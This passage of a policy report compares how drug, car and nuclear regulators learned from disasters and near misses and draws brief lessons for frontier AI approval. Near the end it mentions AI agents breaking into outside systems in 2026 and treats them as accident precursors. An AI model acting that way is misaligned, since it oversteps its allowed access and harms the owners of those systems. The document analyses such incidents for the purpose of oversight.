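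Even these provisions did not guarantee that a trial would reveal a danger to embryos. Grünenthal has said it tested thalidomide by the standards of the time, although people still dispute which tests it ran. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, so a company could have tested it honestly on mice and missed the danger. Scientists learned from the disaster to use several species. An approval system can require such tests only once someone knows they are needed.

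### Why doctors could see one harm and not the other

The best-known thalidomide injury is phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so that a hand or foot may grow almost directly from the trunk. In recent decades, birth-defect registries have recorded it in about 0.6 of every 100,000 births. At that rate, a hospital with 3,000 births a year would see a case about once every 55 years on average, and the chance of three or more in the same year would be about one in a million.

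If one in 100 mothers at this hospital took thalidomide during the sensitive period, and it harmed a fifth of those pregnancies, the hospital would see six affected babies a year. The staff could notice the change without statistics and ask the mothers what they had in common.

Rofecoxib's danger was much harder to recognise. Merck began selling this painkiller as Vioxx in 1999, mainly for arthritis, and withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. For every 100 patients followed for a year, there were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events among those on rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 among those on a placebo.

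A doctor with 100 such patients would therefore expect 0.78 events a year if none took the drug and 1.5 if all did. The doctor would see two or more events in 18% of years without the drug and 44% of years with it. A doctor who saw two in one year would have little reason to blame rofecoxib, especially since each would look like any other heart attack or stroke.

The number of patient-years needed in each group to detect such a difference is approximately:

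n ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₀) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₁ is the yearly rate with the drug and r₀ is the rate without it. The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 0.0150 and 0.0078, the formula gives about 3,400 patient-years in each group. APPROVe had slightly more than 3,000 in each, which was close to the size needed.

The results of an earlier trial, VIGOR, had been a warning in 2000. Among about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those taking rofecoxib had four or five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent at least three quarters of heart attacks to explain the difference, far more than aspirin does.

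David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Americans were having about 1.2 million heart attacks a year, so the drug would have raised the national total by only 1 or 2% while it was on sale. If the estimate is right, rofecoxib injured roughly ten times as many people in one country as thalidomide injured worldwide. The cause of deaths linked to chatbots is similarly hard to establish, because suicides also happen without chatbots.

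| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | September 1937 | October 1957 | May 1999 |
| First harm | September 1937 | 1956, before general sale | Unknown, because nobody can tell which heart attacks it caused |
| First warning | 11 October 1937 | December 1960 for nerve damage, September 1961 for limb defects | 2000 |
| Withdrawal | October 1937 | Late November 1961 in West Germany | 30 September 2004 |
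| Binding US rule | 25 June 1938 | 10 October 1962 | September 2007 |

The 2007 law let the FDA order companies to carry out further safety studies and change warning labels after a drug was on sale.

### Reporting side effects after sale

Even a careful trial is usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also need information from ordinary use. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Doctors could report any suspected reaction without proving that the drug had caused it, and the scheme later opened to nurses, pharmacists and patients. The World Health Organization also created an international monitoring programme after thalidomide, as *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* describes.

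Like NASA's reports from pilots, these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, but analysts can use them to compare drugs. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about other drugs, that is a reason to investigate the first drug.

Most reactions never reach these schemes. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for reactions intensively and then checked how many of them doctors had reported. The median share left unreported was 94% across all the studies and 85% in the 19 that looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

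Small changes in reporting can therefore distort the figures. If doctors report 6 of every 100 reactions one year and 12 the next, the number of reports doubles even though the drug is no more dangerous.

Doctors can fail to report even severe and distinctive injuries. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, almost 72% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, so much higher rates are possible. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals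 know and believe about reporting.

Under-reporting matters less when an injury is rare and distinctive. If doctors had reported only six of every 100 cases of phocomelia, that would have been enough to alarm a regulator. Even doctors who reported every reaction they suspected would have missed most of the harm from rofecoxib, because they had no reason to suspect the drug when an older patient had a heart attack.

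Graham's team avoided this problem by using the medical records of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. They could compare patients who had taken rofecoxib with those who had taken other painkillers, whether or not a doctor had suspected a connection. This kind of study requires records of who took a drug as well as who was harmed.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 amendments

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman asked whether the amendments had caused this fall and whether it had left patients better or worse off.

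Peltzman first built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, based on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if the law had not changed. The actual number averaged 25 fewer a year, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. A comparison with Britain, which did not adopt the same rules, gives his conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

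Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by checking whether doctors prescribed new drugs less after trying them, as he would expect if companies had been misleading doctors before 1962. New chemical entities introduced in 1960–62 had an average of 8.3% of prescriptions in their part of the market after one year and still had 8.3% after four.

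Peltzman used these market shares and the drugs' prices to estimate that patients had wasted very little money on ineffective drugs before 1962 and were now losing far more because useful drugs never reached them. He put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, but warned that his figures were rough orders of magnitude.

This argument depends on doctors being able to tell from experience whether a drug works. Seidman doubts that they generally can without large controlled experiments. Many patients would get better without treatment, and a doctor may credit the drug for their recovery. Steady sales might therefore mean either that a drug worked or that doctors had not noticed it didn't. Peltzman's evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs is stronger than his evidence that they failed to improve quality.

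The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962. This was true, but Peltzman's model had already accounted for the earlier fall. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant change.

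FDA officials also objected to putting a price on a child born without arms or legs. They said the benefits of regulation outweighed the costs, but did not try to measure either.

The FDA took the pharmacologist William Wardell more seriously, because he discussed particular drugs. He compared the United States with Britain and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting useful drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau, Richard Crout, conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered improvements, though he still opposed repealing the amendments.

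Critics had cited practolol, a British heart medicine, as one of the American losses from delay. British doctors later discovered that it could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The example does not refute Wardell's overall comparison, but it shows that later evidence can justify a delay that first looked like a loss.

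Companies had more work to do. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis, an American drug company, submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Some of this growth came before the amendments, since a contraceptive had already needed 12,370 pages in 1962. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon also found that regulation had added substantially to the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

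Regulators learn much more easily from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. A family harmed by a drug can testify in Congress, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said he could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug. An agency that learns only from victims it can identify will tend to become too cautious.

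### Approval before release for AI

Congress created the approval system in response to one disaster and strengthened it in response to another, which people who favour learning from incidents can cite as support. People who want rules before harm can answer that Congress learned not to wait for harm. The 1938 law spared the United States most of the injuries that thalidomide caused elsewhere, though Kelsey was also lucky that other countries had tried the drug first.

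*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It proposes three urgent priorities for anyone who wants such a system within a few years, and four further measures for governments to pursue before applying it to frontier models.

By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. But a medical device has a stated purpose that reviewers can test, for example by comparing a tumour-detection program's answers with confirmed diagnoses. A general-purpose model may write software for one user and give medical advice to another, so its reviewers would first have to decide which uses and dangers to test. The elixir would have failed a basic toxicity test, but thalidomide might have passed the usual tests on mice. An AI approval system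 could likewise approve a dangerous model because nobody had yet thought of the right test.

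## Motor vehicles: from blaming drivers to safety standards and recalls

Cars killed more than 30,000 Americans in most years from 1930 onwards, but Congress did not pass a law requiring national safety standards until 1966. By then it had twice rewritten the law on drugs, after disasters that killed or injured far fewer Americans. The 1966 law came 67 years after the first recorded American death caused by a car, when an electric taxi in New York struck a man stepping off a tram in September 1899.

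Everyone knew that cars killed people, but most of those who worked on road safety, including the manufacturers, blamed the deaths on bad driving. They campaigned for the "three Es": education of drivers, enforcement of traffic law, and engineering, mainly of roads.

What causes a crash and what injures the people in it are separate questions. The evidence on causes seemed to support those who blamed drivers. Police ask who broke which traffic rule, and in most crashes someone broke one. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) cites a 2008 federal study that attributed about 95% of crashes to drivers or road conditions and only 2.4% to vehicle failure. A driver who skids into a tree has probably made a mistake, but whether he dies may still depend on whether the steering column crushes his chest.

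### What injures people in a crash

Some doctors were asking the second question by the 1930s. Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit who repaired the faces of passengers thrown against dashboards, urged manufacturers to pad them. Hugh De Haven came to the subject through aviation, having survived a mid-air collision in 1917 while training as a pilot. He blamed his internal injuries on the buckle of his safety belt. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, often because they landed on something that gave way, such as soft soil.

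The physics is the same in a car. If a body moving at speed v stops within a distance d, its average deceleration is:

a = v² / 2d

A head that hits a rigid dashboard at 30 mph and stops within 2 centimetres undergoes about 460 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end lengthen the stopping distance to half a metre, the figure falls to about 18, even though the driver has made the same mistake.

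De Haven's group at Cornell University's medical college spent the 1950s collecting police and medical reports on car crashes. The same parts kept causing the injuries, including rigid steering columns and doors that burst open and let people fall out. Manufacturers strengthened their door latches, and in 1956 Ford offered padded dashboards and seat belts as extras. But the industry generally believed that safety did not sell, and no law required cars to have safety features.

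William Haddon, a doctor in New York State's health department, helped turn this research into a general method. He divided a crash into the periods before, during and after the impact, and looked in each for something to change about the people, the vehicle or the surroundings. The best remedy may have nothing to do with what started the crash. Suppose a drunk driver dies after hitting a lamp post. A police officer might have stopped him earlier, but the highway department could also have put up a post that snaps on impact, the manufacturer could have fitted a steering column that collapses, and a quicker ambulance might have saved him.

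### Nader, the Corvair and the 1966 Act

In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader brought these ideas to a wide public with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Its first chapter accused General Motors (GM) of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make the car swerve out of control and roll over. GM hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and he became famous when the company's president apologised for this at a Senate hearing in March 1966.

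Deaths in cars and light trucks also rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015). Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

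Solutions were ready, as Kingdon would expect. Congress had already required safety features in cars that the federal government bought, and it told the new agency to base its first standards on existing ones and issue them by the end of January 1967.

Nader's best-known example, the early Corvair, turned out to be doubtful. In 1972 NHTSA reported that it was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than similar cars of its time. This did not undermine the case for the Act, which rested on decades of injury research. But it shows that the event that gets a law passed can be weaker evidence than the research behind it.

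### Standards and the fatality database

The first federal standards took effect on 1 January 1968. Each standard has to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, which usually means a test that a car either passes or fails. For example, under the standard on steering columns, the force on a dummy torso that hits the steering wheel at 15 mph must not exceed 2,500 pounds. Unlike a drug company, a carmaker does not need approval before sale. It certifies that its cars comply, and NHTSA buys some of them to check.

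NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System has covered every fatal crash on US public roads since 1975. State employees compile each entry from police reports, death certificates and other records, and count anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash. A death enters the database whether or not anyone suspects a defect, so the system avoids the under-reporting that weakens schemes for reporting drug side effects. The agency can also divide deaths by estimated miles driven to calculate a fatality rate, which nobody can do with pilots' reports to NASA.

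In 1966, about 5.5 people, including pedestrians and cyclists, died for every 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which is 80% lower, although 36,640 people still died that year. The lowest full-year rate was 1.08, in 2014. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually higher in the second half of a year.

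### How many lives the technology saved

NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, explains the method behind an earlier version of this estimate. For each technology, the agency compared deaths in cars built just before a model received it with deaths in cars built just after. It then combined the results, as in this example of drivers in head-on crashes with other vehicles:

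| Car | Reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths | Lives saved by the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 design, driver not wearing a belt | – | 1,000 | – |
| With a steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| With a lap and shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| With a frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The actual calculation runs from the bottom of the table to the top. The database might show 381 deaths of belted drivers in modern cars. The model removes the effect of the airbags, then the belts, then the steering columns, to calculate that 1,000 drivers would have died in cars of 1960 design. The difference, 619, is the number of lives saved.

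The estimate of 860,000 lives saved depends on a comparison with a world in which cars never improved after 1960 and nobody wore a seat belt. Mashaw and Harfst find such a world hard to believe in, since manufacturers would surely have made some improvements without being told to. NHTSA's analysts tried to allow for this in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), which attributes 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64%, to the federal standards and the rest to technology that manufacturers adopted voluntarily. But the agency's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

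More than half of the total comes from seat belts, which saved an estimated 457,578 lives according to IIHS's *Seat belts*, a page from an insurance industry research institute. Most cars had belts long before most people wore them, and in 1983 fewer than 15% of people did. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts in 1984, other states followed, and the estimated number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988. Getting most of the benefit from the federal standard that put belts in cars took a second round of laws, which applied to drivers and passengers.

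Other changes made driving safer too, including better roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care. An NHTSA analysis from 2004, which Mashaw and Harfst discuss, estimated that without any of the vehicle technologies, the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would still have fallen from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25, so on these figures the technologies cut the risk of a mile driven that year by 43%. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that nearly three quarters of the fall since 1960 did not depend on the technologies. Their subtraction is correct, but it makes the technologies look less effective than they were, because the other changes had left fewer deaths for them to prevent.

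### Did drivers cancel out the gain?

Sam Peltzman, the critic of the 1962 drug amendments, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the car standards had not reduced deaths. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman pointed out that these studies assumed people would keep driving the same way, even though drivers have less reason to slow down when a crash is less likely to kill them.

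He fitted a statistical model to deaths from 1947 to 1965 and projected it forward to 1972 to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. About as many had actually died. He also found signs that fewer people were dying inside cars and more pedestrians were being killed, as you would expect if drivers felt safer and took more risks. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out almost all of the standards' benefit.

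His data, however, ended only four years after the first standards took effect. Mashaw and Harfst note that a standard may need six to eight years to produce significant benefits, because it applies only to new cars and people keep their old ones. A small benefit in 1972 would have been hard to separate from errors in the projection.

Later researchers had better data. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and deaths across US states over time. Greater belt use reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The benefit was smaller than NHTSA had assumed, however. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but not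 by enough to cancel out the protection. Racing drivers gain more from taking risks than commuters do, so this is probably close to a worst case.

Peltzman was right that a crash test cannot show how many lives a device will save. But later research has mostly not supported his claim that riskier driving completely offset the lives saved by safety devices.

### From writing standards to ordering recalls

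The 1966 Act also let the government oversee recalls of defective cars, though Congress expected little from this. Recalls suit cars better than they would suit the cheap padlocks described earlier, because cars are registered and manufacturers can write to their owners. NHTSA can investigate complaints and order a recall, but manufacturers start most recalls themselves. They must tell the agency when they find a safety defect and, since 1974, repair it free of charge. By 1980, though, owners were bringing in only about half of recalled vehicles.

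*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes how recalls had become NHTSA's main activity by the mid-1980s. NHTSA and its predecessors issued an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976, but only 19 a year over the following decade. Recalls covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

The courts were one reason. Manufacturers could challenge a standard before it took effect, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases decided in its first decade or so. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a required technology was feasible, but the most ambitious standards were meant to make manufacturers develop technology they were not yet selling, so this evidence could not exist. In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule on airbags and automatic belts because the test procedure was not objective enough, and in 1978 another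 court ruled against a standard on antilock brakes.

Judges were much more generous to the agency in recall cases. It could prove a defect by showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain the failures or show that they had hurt anyone.

Politicians also pushed the agency away from standards and toward recalls. Many cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it and complained to Congress in huge numbers. The same year, Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks or belt buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The same law strengthened the agency's recall powers. The White House later began to demand cost-benefit analysis of new standards, but not of recalls.

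Mashaw and Harfst argue that American courts and politicians are generally suspicious of rules that restrict companies before anyone has been harmed, and much more comfortable with responses to products that have already failed. If they are right, a regulator that learns of a danger early may have trouble acting on it, even when Congress has given the regulator the power to do so.

The change probably led to more deaths, because recalls cannot help in the great majority of crashes, where nothing on the car has broken. Seven standards that originated in the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002. Recalls do some good. One econometric study that Mashaw and Harfst cite suggests that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%, but they consider the evidence thin.

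The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed their account in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He agreed that the number of rules had fallen after 1976, but said that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number and that recalls had not increased in response to its court cases. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of their importance. By their account, few of the standards issued between 1987 and 2002 had any measurable effect, and later ones mostly required what manufacturers were already installing or planning to install.

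Simons and colleagues judge the recent standards more favorably. They find that regulation now arrives earlier in the life of a new technology, and credit regulation with 69% of the lives saved in 2019. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, offers evidence for both sides. It was in about half of new light trucks but only a fifth of new cars in 2007, and NHTSA required it in all of them from the 2012 model year. The two sides disagree about how many of the remaining buyers would have got it without the requirement.

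Automatic emergency braking has followed a similar path. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and NHTSA later adopted a standard that it expects to prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries. Potter reports that in 2026 the agency delayed the compliance deadline by two years.

### The TREAD Act and the General Motors ignition switch

A regulator that relies on recalls has to find out about defects quickly. In the 1990s the tread began peeling off some Firestone tyres at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. An analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA in 1998 that he had found 21 tyre failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres.

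Congress responded with the TREAD Act in November 2000, less than three months after Firestone announced a recall. The act required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular early-warning data, including claims about deaths and injuries, and counts of customer complaints and warranty repairs. The reports began in 2003, as GM was selling the first cars with a faulty ignition switch.

In November 2004 one of those cars, a Saturn Ion, ran off a road in Texas and hit a tree, killing the passenger, who was the driver's boyfriend. The driver, Candice Anderson, had a trace of an anti-anxiety drug in her blood. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide in 2007, and believed for a decade that she had caused his death. A judge cleared her in 2014, after GM had linked the crash to the switch.

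The switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, made the steering and brakes harder to use, and cut the power to the airbags. GM engineers had noted a problem with the switch in 2001, before the Ion went on sale. Customers and motoring journalists reported stalls soon after the Chevrolet Cobalt, which used the same switch, appeared in 2004. GM classed the stalls as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer to the side of the road. In 2005 it told dealers to suggest that owners take heavy items off their key rings.

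In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but left the part number unchanged, which made the fault much harder to trace. Anyone comparing crashes in older and newer Cobalts would find that the newer ones were safer, but the company's records showed the same switch in both.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigated a crash that had killed two teenagers in a Cobalt, and his report linked the airbags' failure to open to the position of the key. Later that year, an NHTSA official proposed a formal investigation of airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions. His colleagues decided that the data did not show a clear trend compared with similar cars, and the agency did not open an investigation.

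NHTSA received more than 260 complaints over 11 years about GM cars that suddenly switched off, according to a later count by *The New York Times*. But the agency's early-warning system sorted problems by component, so a stall and an airbag that failed to open went into different categories. Investigators had to know that the airbags lost power when the key moved to connect the two problems, and for years neither GM's investigators nor NHTSA's worked this out.

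These deaths were also hard to spot among all the others on the road. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, roughly one for every 3,000 of the more than 370,000 deaths on American roads between 2004 and 2013. Many of the crashes had another plausible explanation, such as speed or alcohol, and a defect that kills people only after the car has left the road is easy to mistake for bad driving.

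A lawsuit exposed the fault. Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. Her parents sued GM, and an engineer working for their lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they were different. GM began its recall in February 2014, 13 years after its engineers' first warning and more than nine years after the Texas crash. It then extended the recall to about 2.6 million cars. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed for such a delay, and Congress tripled the limit the following year.

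Much of the early-warning data consists of quarterly totals, which show a trend only if someone has chosen the right category to count. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report individual crashes involving automated vehicles.

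## Nuclear power: learning when serious accidents are few

NHTSA has tens of thousands of road deaths a year to learn from. The commercial nuclear plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects have had one severe reactor accident since the agency opened in 1975, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The NRC could have learned the most important lesson of that accident 18 months earlier, from a near miss in Ohio.

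### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Both plants had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off water to one of the steam generators that take heat from the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo. The plant was six months old and running at 9% power. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open.

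The reactor was now losing water through the valve. But as the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in that tank. They saw the level rising and cut back the emergency cooling pumps. They took 20 to 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and close a second valve behind it. The core was producing little heat at such low power, and it was not damaged.

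The operators were following their training. A pressurizer completely filled with water has no cushion of steam to absorb a surge in pressure, so instructors told crews never to let that happen. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew on the same grounds in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

Three Mile Island's second reactor was at about full power when its relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed. When they saw the water level rise, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for over two hours while the top of the core boiled dry and broke up. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the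 Kemeny Commission) concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if the crew had not cut the flow.

Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The main damage was financial. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, but it never ran again.

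Several people saw the danger in time, but nobody told the other plants. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the Davis-Besse event would have uncovered the core at full power. An NRC official warned of the same operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent his analysis to both the manufacturer and the NRC.

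In 1974 United Airlines had no system for sending its warning to TWA. In the nuclear case, the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the regulator had both investigated the event. The company had fewer than ten reactors running in the United States, and one letter to their owners might have prevented the accident. But as Corcoran (2004) remarks in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the warnings are easier to pick out now than they were then. US plants filed about 19,400 reports of abnormal events between 1969 and 1979, and someone had to recognise which ones mattered.

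### Estimating how close each event came

By the time of the accident, US plants had accumulated a little over 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). One accident in that time is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one accident in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000. With the 70 or so reactors then in service, that range is equivalent to anything from one accident a year to one every 230 years.

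The NRC learns more from the record by studying precursors. An expert committee recommended the idea in 1978, and the NRC's programme began in the summer of 1979. The law requires plants to report failures of safety equipment and departures from their licence conditions. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe. Doctors who see a drug reaction face no comparable inspection or penalties.

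Analysts then work out what else would have had to go wrong. They use an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome.

Suppose a plant discovers that one of its two backup generators would not have started at any time in the past 73 days, a fifth of a year. If the plant loses outside power once every 40 years on average, the chance of losing it in that period was 0.005. Say the other generator fails to start one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power or cool the core some other way one time in 20:

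0.005 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000005

With both generators working, the risk would have been 50 times smaller, so the fault added about 5 in a million to the probability of core damage. If outside power had actually failed, the analysts would have taken that as given and dropped the 0.005. The NRC generally sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and it calls an event significant at one in 1,000, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

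Adding these probabilities gives the number of accidents that the events would have produced on average. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists seven significant precursors for 1978, a year with no severe accident:

| Date in 1978 | Plant | What went wrong | Estimated probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments misled the crew and the steam generators dried out | 0.3 |
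| 25 March | Farley 1 | Emergency water pumps were ineffective | 0.01 |
| 13 April | Calvert Cliffs 1 | Outside power and a backup generator failed | 0.005 |
| 23 April | Three Mile Island 2 | Steam relief valves stuck open | 0.006 |
| 14 May | St. Lucie 1 | Outside power failed while a generator was out for maintenance | 0.005 |
| 28 July | Beaver Valley 1 | Outside power and a backup generator failed | 0.006 |
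| 27 November | Salem 1 | An electrical fault shut down the reactor and emergency pumps did not start | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.337 |

So at the 1978 rate, the industry could have expected about one severe accident every three years, or one in roughly 200 reactor-years. A count of accidents alone would have shown none that year. But Rancho Seco accounts for nearly 90% of the total. If its true figure was 0.03, the total drops to 0.067, so the estimate depends heavily on how well analysts judged a single event.

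In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) found 169 precursors in 19,400 reports and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that estimate. According to the preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. It was controversial in the industry, as a 1983 NRC letter acknowledges, because it was much higher than expected. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 74 precursors in ten years, two of which made up about 65% of the total risk.

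The lessons of Three Mile Island may have made plants safer. Sattison gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–79 and 0.16 for 1980–81, and the fall is still about sevenfold if the accident itself is excluded from the first figure. But the later period covers only two years, and Sattison advises against reading long-term trends from the programme's reports because its methods kept changing.

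### What the model leaves out

An event tree can assign probabilities only to the accident paths its analysts include. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which introduced this kind of analysis for US reactors, included small leaks and found them much more likely than large pipe breaks and capable of the same damage. Before 1979, the NRC made little use of this finding and concentrated on large pipe breaks. The Kemeny Commission noted that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within 400 reactor-years.

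The models left out other paths altogether. The first precursor models covered only four kinds of starting event, so analysts had to build special trees for anything unusual. In 1990 they scored 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to its plant models until the end of 2017. As of 2024, most models still left out fires and floods starting inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those risks separately. Yet one of the worst precursors on record was a fire. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama set cables alight, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC estimates the probability that this would have led to core damage at 0.4.

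The score can also be a poor guide to what other plants should learn. The NRC rates the 1977 event at Davis-Besse at one in 1,000, lower than any of the seven from 1978, although it most closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. The score estimates the danger to that reactor on that day, and the same mistake was far more dangerous at full power. Treating the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 as precursors is harder, because there is no agreed event tree for an AI catastrophe.

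### Plants that inspect one another

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission within two weeks of the accident, and it reported that October. It found failings at every level. In the control room, for example, more than 100 alarms went off, and there was no way to silence the unimportant ones. One of the plant's operators had complained about the control room after the April 1978 event in the table, but the company had done nothing.

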